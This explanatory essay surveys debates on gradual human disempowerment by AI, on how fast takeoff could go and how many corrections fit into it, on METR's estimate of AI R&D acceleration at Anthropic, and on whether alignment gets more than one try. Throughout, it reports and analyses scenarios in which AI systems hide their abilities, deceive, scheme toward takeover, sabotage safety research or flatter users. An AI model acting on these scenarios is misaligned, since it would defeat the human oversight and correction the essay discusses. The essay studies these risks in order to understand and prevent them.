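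States that live mainly on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many are autocracies, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so it doesn't show what would happen if it no longer needed any of them.

The argument about culture is harder to state precisely. In the past, a group whose customs left it unable to feed or defend itself tended to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud gives the extreme example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. If AI does the work and the fighting, a group's culture could become bad for people without the group dying out or having to change. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, and pass ideas to one another.

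Aligning each AI with its user would not necessarily help. Duvenaud points out that people regret the time they spend on clickbait and its makers know it is bad, but anyone who makes something better gets fewer views. An AI that faithfully served one of these makers would still get fewer views if it made something better.

### How losing one kind of power makes the others harder to keep

People might use political power to protect their jobs, or public opinion to restrain their government. Kulveit and colleagues think this will become difficult because the economy, culture and the state all affect one another. Companies that replace workers with AI get richer, and can spend some of that money on persuading politicians and the public to allow more replacement. AI may also give the state much more influence over what citizens think, which would make it harder for them to organise against the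 companies or the state.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop in government. Outrage over selected issues makes public debate look inefficient, so institutions hand more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions, until they can no longer challenge the ones AI makes. They keep the right to vote, but voting no longer gives them much power.

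People could start losing control while they still appear to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. Such a team's work might reflect human values less well than the work of people without AI, but the team could still win because it is faster or more capable. So keeping a person on every team would not guarantee that people stayed in control.

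Kulveit and colleagues expect the feedback that protects people to start failing once AI begins to displace them, and to keep getting weaker. There may be a point of no return along the way, but they don't name a threshold, such as a percentage of jobs automated, or give any other way to recognise it.

### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells an earlier story of this kind. Companies buy software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies trade mostly with one another and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside it. They give their workers generous retirement packages and sell the public cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do any harm. Countries that regulate them strictly fall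 behind or loosen their rules. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether they are serving humanity or just appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people depend on them for basic needs. In one version, governments could shut them down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out. Critch varies who gets automated first and whether banks adapt, but the ending stays the same. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI or company would not be enough, because competition would push others to take over its part.

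### "We can't stop it" and "we won't stop it"

A commenter on *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* proposed a definition of a critical try that would include Critch's story. Under this definition, people face a critical try when they can start a new process that has a significant chance of going badly and making doom much more likely, and they are unlikely to stop it once it starts, either because "we can't stop it" or because "we won't stop it".

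Early in Critch's scenario, governments could ban the management software, but a country that did so alone would fall behind. Later, they can't shut down the companies without a civil war. An agreement between governments might work at the early stage, when the main obstacle is fear of falling behind, but at the later stage they would still depend on the companies even if they all agreed.

The commenter also changed Yudkowsky's claim about learning. In a gradual loss of control, people could learn enough from less dangerous situations, but the commenter expected that they wouldn't without a huge effort.

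The commenter thinks the most likely near-term failure begins when more capable AI makes it a disadvantage to keep people in control. AI systems might later gain a decisive strategic advantage as a result. Duvenaud similarly thinks people will probably lose influence gradually for a while, perhaps until much of the military is automated, and then lose the rest quickly in something like a coup. Gradual disempowerment could therefore lead to the stages that Christiano and Carlsmith describe.

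Someone asked the commenter whether any person or group has control now. If nobody does, the danger might be that people fail to gain it. Another reply was that no group can currently stop everyone in the world from doing a particular kind of research. The International Atomic Energy Agency comes closest, mainly by restricting access to physical materials. These replies are a fair challenge to the idea of "losing control", especially since Duvenaud thinks people's control over their governments is already weak. He expects them to lose mostly bargaining power.

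### Whether aligned AI would warn people in time

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model Scott Alexander reviewed, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people with truthful AI advisers would presumably ask them where events were leading. He doesn't see how the dozens of people who control the leading states and AI companies could all lose power while superintelligent assistants were warning them about it. He also thinks the group would be small enough to reach an agreement.

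Davidson compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating brings a gain today but can lead to retaliation later. For example, two countries might each gain 3 points a year if they cooperate and 1 point if both race. A country that races alone gains 5 points in the first year, but its rival races too from then on. Compared with cooperating, it gets 2 extra points once and loses 2 every year afterwards, so it benefits from cheating only if it values each year less than half as much as the year before. But if a year's lead were enough to win permanently, the rival could not retaliate, and this reason to cooperate would disappear.

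Duvenaud calls aligned AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doesn't think it guarantees a good outcome. People can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have fully obedient AI, since it could help them organise a very effective protest or even a coup. Officials might then keep these systems for themselves and give everyone else a restricted version.

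Davidson also tried to argue the other side and found it more convincing than he expected. Companies might stop offering truthful AI because its warnings made them look bad and their customers preferred flattery. Countries might struggle to check whether a rival's AI would keep a promise. Their own AI would have to inspect the rival AI's code and training data, but the rival might suspect it of spying.

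He still wasn't persuaded that this was a major risk. He expected AI companies' employees to want truthful models for their own use, even if the public didn't. He guessed that a scenario where alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

### Whether owners and voters would keep their power

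People who lose their wages may still have other income. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to people who own capital, and their AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, competition might push those wages down to little more than the systems' running costs, or governments could tax the wages heavily. He therefore expects a small number of owners and officials to become extremely powerful, while most other people lose influence.

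Kulveit replied in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that legal rights don't always bring real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has much say over what it collects or how the government spends the money. Property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them, and people without jobs have less to fall back on if they lose their savings.

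Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than its nominal leader, who might then do little more than approve the institution's decisions. If the systems served a president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship, and he thinks both the state and its citizens would resist that.

Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, James II was overthrown, and Louis XVI's execution gave later British kings a good reason to compromise. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and others then surrendering peacefully. The British monarchy is therefore a poor example of losing power without a struggle, although it does show that someone can keep a title long after losing most of its power.

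Even if Davidson is right about owners, nearly everyone is still disempowered if a few thousand people keep control while eight billion lose it. But whether owners keep control matters for prevention, because better-aligned AI would do little to stop a few owners from taking control, and could even help them if it served only them.

### Whether people would have time to react

Davidson thinks researchers can leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. People might not notice an AI takeover or a coup until it was too late, but they could watch a gradual process, understand it better as it developed, and use AI to help them respond. Like Shulman, he doubts that AI would stay only partly aligned for long, because millions of AI systems could be working on alignment. Researchers interviewed for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) say instead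 that the time to prepare is now.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. English textile workers known as Luddites attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better at organising, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects that fear of powerful AI could cause sudden social conflict before such AI arrives.

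Resistance doesn't always succeed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived. A strike also works only while an employer needs the strikers. In the earlier tax example, suppose the share of revenue that comes from wages falls by a tenth each year. At first, a strike by half of all workers costs the government 30 per cent of its revenue. If the government gives in only when it would lose at least 15 per cent, a strike of that size stops working after about six and a half years. A protest movement that took eight years to organise would be too late, even if everyone had seen the problem coming.

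Jedlička also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs or businesses depend on it, which could make it harder for a country to change course. He thinks a worldwide loss of control is less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and will adopt AI at different speeds. A region that moved slowly could learn from the others' mistakes. But it would have to withstand competition from the faster regions, which the stricter countries in Critch's story fail to do.

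## How much time a compressed takeoff leaves for correction

Davidson takes comfort in the idea that people could see gradual disempowerment happening and respond to it, but a gradual process can still be short. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that most people wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. He expects this to take years rather than decades, and sees a real chance that it will take only months.

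He also thinks AI could easily go from doing a tiny part of all intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. This doesn't require a leap. Suppose AI does 2 per cent of the work today, and the amount it does for each hour of human work grows at a fixed rate:

| Growth in AI's work relative to people's | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
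| Threefold a year | 2% | 6% | 16% | 36% | 62% |
| Tenfold a year | 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |

The growth rate is constant within each row, but somebody who saw only the 2 per cent figure would probably think AI didn't matter much yet.

Keeping AI away from weapons might not add much time either. Christiano guessed that it would take less than a year to go from AI only doing research to killer robots being everywhere and AI controlling everything.

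### How forecasters turned this into dates

Davidson's 2023 model made this kind of reasoning more precise. It gives a median of about three years between AI that could do a fifth of human work and AI that could do all of it. Progress in the model depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the programs use it.

As AI becomes able to do more tasks, it earns developers more money to spend on hardware and does more of the research on better chips and programs. The spending and the research both raise effective compute, which lets AI do still more tasks.

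Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all the work as to do a fifth of it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI takes four years to go from doing a fifth of the work to doing all of it. If feedback from AI's own contribution raises that growth to a hundredfold a year, it takes two years.

AI 2027, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes a much shorter transition. In it, AI becomes better at coding than the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, the developers pause at the last minute to solve alignment. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that even this ending was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

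His forecasts have since moved in both directions, and they refer to different milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
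|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| September 2025 | Superintelligence | 2029 |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

One reason for the delay in 2025 was an experiment by METR, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them but believed the tools had sped them up. Kokotajlo concluded that people at AI companies who reported large gains were probably overestimating them too.

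AI then improved faster at coding than he had expected. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he estimated that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months, instead of every five and a half. He also estimated that AI could replace programmers once it could complete coding tasks that take a person one year, down from his earlier estimate of three.

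A serious weakness of this method is that nobody knows what length of task would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, though the dates hardly changed. If AI makes programmers 50 per cent faster today and this gain doubles every six months, they will be 200 per cent faster in a year and 800 per cent faster in two.

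Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI's contribution to the speed-up is about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

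Other forecasters expect more time. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives only a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Because these forecasts are so far apart, and Kokotajlo's own has moved by a year or more within a few months, planning safety work around any one date would be reckless. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a good plan must work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

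### How many corrections fit

The length of a takeoff matters because each correction takes time. People have to notice that an AI is misbehaving, find out why, repair it, and put the repaired version into use everywhere. Suppose detection takes two months, diagnosis one, repair two and rollout one, for a total of six months. Suppose also that AI's ability doubles twelve times during the takeoff, to about 4,000 times its starting level.

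| Length of takeoff | Corrections that fit, one after another | Growth in ability during each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 12 | 2-fold |
| 3 years | 6 | 4-fold |
| 1 year | 2 | 64-fold |

In the six-year takeoff, the best AI is twice as capable as the one that failed when developers deploy the repaired system, and the repair has a fair chance of still working. In the one-year takeoff, the best AI is 64 times as capable by then, and developers would have little reason to trust a repair based on the old failure.

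Doubling the speed of progress squares how much AI grows in the time it takes to make a correction. Twofold growth becomes fourfold, and fourfold becomes sixteenfold. The one-year takeoff would finish in six months, within the time people need to make a single correction.

If a fault first appears in the last six months of a takeoff, people can't finish correcting it before the takeoff ends. Those six months are a twelfth of a six-year takeoff but half of a one-year takeoff.

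Progress may also speed up along the way. Suppose it starts at the pace of the six-year takeoff and doubles in speed every year:

| Period | Doublings of ability per year | Corrections that fit | Growth in ability during each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 2 | 2-fold |
| Second year | 4 | 2 | 4-fold |
| Next nine months | 8 | 1.5 | 16-fold |

Anyone who extended the first year's trend would expect to have time for twelve corrections. The takeoff would actually last two years and nine months, which is enough time for only five and a half. Half of the twelve doublings would come in the last nine months, even though ability would never jump suddenly.

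These numbers are invented, and "ability" has no natural unit, but people can measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with METR's older estimate of seven, though the change could be partly an artefact. During a six-month correction, the length would grow 1.8-fold at the older rate and 3.3-fold at the newer one.

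The time it takes to correct real faults also varies a great deal. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, because users could see what was wrong. But Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the system that assigns rewards, and this affected three models before the company dealt with it. The faults that matter most here will probably take longest to detect, since an AI that is seeking power has a reason to hide it.

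The tables show a limit on how often people can learn from one repair before attempting the next, not on how many faults they can fix, since developers can work on many at once. This limit matters most if one problem hides another, as Yudkowsky fears deception will.

### The pace at Anthropic

For its November estimate, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on the company's models, computing power and staffing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

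The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the results depend on how METR analyses the index. The last column of the table below applies each result to a correction that takes six months.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period | Progress during a six-month correction, at the earlier pace |
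|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1 times | 6.6 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 8.4 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 11.4 months |
| Highest of METR's alternatives | 2.9 times | 17.4 months |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. It guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

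METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the other evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, argues that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up much more than twofold. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each had contributed half and only the second sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work increases, finding methods three times as fast requires nine times as much work.

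Good ideas also get harder to find as research goes on, so Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, twelvefold, but this is weak support for the estimate because programmers in METR's earlier experiment thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

In Cotra's scenario, each researcher does ten days' work for every day that passes outside the company. During a three-month government inquiry, they would do thirty months' work. If the acceleration is self-reinforcing, she thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

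Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own work could plausibly be the cause. Early in November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

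METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If they had, Anthropic took nearly four months to announce that it had met the threshold, even though it was already looking for the change. At double speed, the company would have made about eight months' progress in that time.

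### What outsiders can see

People outside the companies mostly have to judge progress from published models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic modelled AECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above that trend, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released about two months earlier. At the old rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record about a week after it was set. Two releases from different companies are not enough to show that the faster rate will last.

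Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that progress took one step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. He says someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that view. Even some close observers had expected less, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

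In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggested that companies could give outsiders earlier notice by publishing their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they had released anything. They could also report how much of their code AI had both written and reviewed, which would show how much authority people had handed to AI. She called a measured increase in the pace of discovery a very clear but very late signal. METR's assessment provided roughly that signal thirteen months after the interview.

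### Whether AI can speed up correction too

In 2022, Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that if AI speeds up all research, it should also speed up the research that makes AI safe. He expects AI to improve itself by doing research the way people do, and to get better at this gradually. It should be able to suggest ideas and find flaws in proposals well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks, it should also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research.

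Yudkowsky imagines AI systems that hide their abilities until they are ready to strike. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training would select against systems that hid what they could do. People would therefore see useful but less powerful systems first. He concedes that this doesn't eliminate the problem, because AI might fail to solve alignment just as people had.

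How much AI's help would matter depends on which parts of a correction it speeds up. Take the six-month correction again, and suppose that AI progress has doubled in speed:

| Steps that AI makes ten times as fast | Length of a correction | Progress in that time, at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Diagnosis and repair | 3.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Detection, diagnosis and repair | 1.5 months | 3 months |

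Before the acceleration, AI made six months' worth of progress during each correction. If AI makes only diagnosis and repair ten times as fast, people end up slightly worse off than before. They end up much better off only if AI speeds up detection too. So Christiano's argument is strongest if AI can reveal faults that people would otherwise take months to notice, and if people can trust its reports.

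METR measured progress in AI's abilities but not in alignment, so its findings don't show whether alignment has sped up as much. It may not have, because the clearest gains are on tasks with definite answers, and many questions about an AI's motives don't have them.

Cotra described to 80,000 Hours how people might use the decisive period. Once AI has automated most AI research, ten or more years of ordinary progress might fit into one or two. She wants companies to move as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to alignment and other defences, such as fixing security holes and preparing for engineered diseases. Each generation of AI would help people control the next. Cotra is fairly optimistic about this plan, but only under several conditions:

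- **Enough time.** There must be a period when AI is very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable. Without a special effort to slow down, it should last at least six months or a year. If AI goes from general competence to superintelligence in days or weeks, the plan fails.
- **Notice.** People must be able to tell that the period is approaching.
- **The right skills.** AI must be good at more than improving AI. Much safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so Cotra expects AI to be useful there. It may be much worse at designing policies or negotiating. AI that is good at AI research might help to fill these gaps.
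- **Work that people can rely on.** A misaligned AI might sabotage alignment research, and it would have similar reasons to sabotage defences against bioweapons. If people check everything, they lose speed. If they don't, they may hand AI the power to take over.

Companies would also have to cooperate, because a company that diverted its AI to safety work when its competitors did not could lose its lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to help with safety. But Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, noted that no company had committed to using a particular share of its AI labour for safety work.

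Giving safety research a larger share of AI labour could make a considerable difference. Suppose a company uses 10 per cent of its AI labour for safety and the rest to make AI more capable, then switches to an even split. Safety research gets five times as much labour, while capabilities research loses 44 per cent. If the speed of research grows only with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's calculation about Anthropic, safety research becomes 2.2 times as fast and capabilities research slows by about a quarter. This assumes that each kind of research keeps the same computing power for experiments, but the company would also have to decide how to divide that.

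Some preparations can't wait for AI's help. Even with a clever plan, factories need time to produce protective equipment and vaccines, so Cotra thinks people should build up stockpiles now.

When she gave the interview, Cotra expected that in the early 2030s AI would outperform the best human experts at all remote work. If the naive extrapolation in her November 2026 post is right, people could reach the decisive period several years earlier, with much less of this preparation done.

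Christiano has become more worried about the time available. He told Patel in November 2026 that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI to find a solution while progress is fastest.

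He therefore wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence partway through the takeoff, and American companies would be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. In the worked example, a theft could stop people from making the next correction even if they had found the fault quickly.

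### How slow adoption could add time

An AI that can do a job may wait years before anyone gives it that job. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander starts from the moment when AI is intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge work, and estimates how long several later developments would take:

| Development | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
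| AI does at least half of knowledge jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after they became invaluable. Companies adopting AI also have to deal with regulation, train their staff and fit it into their existing systems. Alexander thinks AI would probably have to be both superhuman and widely used before people could no longer stop it, so slow adoption would delay that point. If each correction took six months, there would be time for twenty in ten years and six in three years.

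He mentions two ways people might have less time. AI could organise its own adoption by doing the work that a company would otherwise need specialists for. It could also become extremely persuasive before it was widely used, and convince people not to stop it.

Slow adoption would also give people less practice at correcting AI in hospitals, banks and armies before much more capable systems became available for the same jobs. By Alexander's median estimates, AI surpasses the top human geniuses six years before weaker AI is doing half of knowledge jobs.

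Judging by sales, businesses don't seem slow to adopt AI. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company speeds up. Revenue also measures only what customers spend, and a business can spend heavily on AI without giving it control over anything important.

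Slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection inside AI companies, which can use a new model for research before they release it. Anthropic's researchers already do this.

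## Whether gradual progress gives more than one try

If AI takes several years to go from useful to uncontrollable, developers will be able to find and repair many faults along the way. Some people conclude that nobody has to get alignment right first time. Others reply that no amount of practice on weak systems counts as a try at controlling one that could take over. The argument has run since 2022, and it often mixes up four claims:

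- Some alignment failures would leave people unable to try again.
- The first such failure would come from one system at one moment.
- What people learn from weaker systems still applies to dangerous ones.
- Companies and governments act on what researchers learn.

Someone can accept that a failure would be irreversible and still expect gradual progress to help a great deal if its lessons carry over and people use them.

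### Christiano's answer in 2022

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts the first, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, for example, and standards for understanding the inside of an AI system that current methods don't meet. Christiano expects them to learn a lot about what works through ordinary research.

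He expects lessons to carry over partly because developers will keep training AI as it becomes more intelligent. He sees nothing in foreseeable methods that would force them to train a system at a low level of intelligence and then rely on it to behave well after a drastic leap to a high one. He compares training to animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

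Christiano thinks the critical try makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. When a bridge collapses, the engineers who defended its design lose the argument. With AI, he expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. Researchers can study a laboratory failure, but somebody still has to decide whether it resembles the real danger, and a company that thinks it doesn't can keep selling its product. In 2019 Christiano gave humanity about a 50-50 chance of rising to a challenge like this, and the response to Covid-19 made him less confident.

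He also answers Yudkowsky's argument that deception will hide many other problems until late. Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die regardless of the other problems, and if they succeed, they can then study the rest. If they have a 60 per cent chance of solving deception and a 60 per cent chance of solving everything else, their overall chance is 36 per cent whichever they face first.

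Christiano's reply doesn't account for time. If deception and the problem it hides each take three years to solve, researchers who can work on both at once need three years in total. They need six if they can't see the hidden problem until they have solved deception. His reply is therefore much stronger for a long takeoff than for a short one.

### Kosoy's doubt about experiments without theory

In a later review of Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that experiments can be valuable, especially when a solid theory tells researchers how to interpret the results and extend them to new cases. AI has no such theory. Nobody knows exactly when a deep-learning system will correctly apply what it has learned to unfamiliar situations, or why tiny changes to a picture can make the system misidentify it. A safety method could therefore pass its tests and later fail in a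 way that nobody could have predicted from those tests. Kosoy expects people to learn something as they build more powerful systems, but worries that they won't learn enough in time.

Kosoy also doubts the breeding comparison, because the humans being bred might learn to game the breeders' measure of friendliness, and because friendly humans might be much easier to produce than aligned AI.

The review placed Yudkowsky in the camp that hopes to solve problems on paper. Yudkowsky objected that he doesn't expect paper solutions to work either, and that he thinks humanity should back off and make people more intelligent before trying again. So his disagreement with Christiano is about more than whether theory is better than experiment. Kosoy is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because of optimism about Kosoy's own theoretical research.

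### How trial and error can fail slowly

In August 2022 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, published *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He thinks that if people can solve alignment by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, they will probably survive. Researchers should therefore concentrate on cases where this process breaks down. A sudden jump in ability is one well-known cause, but most of his examples don't need a jump:

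- An executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before.
- An AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly. Its user never thinks to ask whether anyone could turn it into a bomb.
- A medieval lord watches an enemy making gunpowder. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. He doesn't know enough to judge which is right.
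- Leaded petrol makes engines run more smoothly. The harm to people takes decades to show up, and only after very wide use.

People eventually took lead out of petrol, so the last example is a mistake that was corrected, though slowly. But Wentworth points out that lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive. A stronger effect of that kind could weaken people's ability to respond before they found the cause.

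A commenter on the essay objected that it treats trial and error as something that either works or doesn't. There is a wide range in between, where the outcome depends on the number of attempts. In the earlier worked example, a six-year takeoff left time for twelve corrections, a three-year takeoff for six and a one-year takeoff for two. If each correction had a 15 per cent chance of solving the underlying problem, the chance of solving it in time would be 86, 62 or 28 per cent respectively. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the problem stays the same. As AI gets more capable, the problem may change, and people may find that they have solved only an earlier version of it.

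### Collier and Harms on what counts as a shot

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that this claim tacitly assumes today's AI is so different from superintelligence that studying it teaches people nothing. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

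Collier's evidence is that AI has so far improved fairly predictably. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but researchers have had plenty of time to study systems in between. Developers have also fixed some alarming behaviour. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage. By the time of the review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and she says such open hostility had become extremely rare.

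But Collier agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that methods which worked on a 2023 model may not work on much more capable and independent ones. Her argument therefore holds only if something more general carries over, such as a better understanding of how training goes wrong.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid noticed so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People already have spacecraft, and everything they have learned from flying them improves their chance of success. But it doesn't give them a second attempt, because everyone dies if the first one fails.

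Harms also gives what he considers the best version of Collier's argument. In this version, people will spend some time with AI of roughly human intelligence before they face anything radically superhuman. They will fail often with the weaker systems, but will learn enough from those failures to succeed with every system that could destroy them. Harms compares this to a video game in which a player gains experience by fighting weak enemies before meeting the final one.

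He thinks there is some truth in the idea that gradual progress gives more than one try, and wants progress to be slow partly for that reason. But an AI that tries to take over and fails gives people experience only with AI that is too weak to take over. What they learn from aligning it must still apply to AI that is strong enough. He suspects that the first AI able to take over might also be the first to put much effort into scheming, since scheming would not have helped earlier ones. He isn't sure of this, and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

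Harms also denies that the book's argument depends on a sudden takeoff. He says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote its fictional takeover around an AI that can't improve itself much until after people have lost power. They also say they could have told a story about thousands of AIs waiting for a good moment to act together.

By his account, Yudkowsky thinks current research is insufficient, and Collier was wrong to say that he considers it irrelevant. A commenter on Vaniver's LessWrong repost of the review also thought "insufficient" was the clearer word. The commenter noted that the book treats researchers who study the inner workings of AI as heroes, but warns that people who can see an AI's bad intentions may still not know how to build one without them.

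Collier replied in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book fails to address a strong argument that people might be fine if progress is gradual. She did not claim that they definitely would be. She suspected that her real disagreement with Harms was about whether gradual progress implies more than one try.

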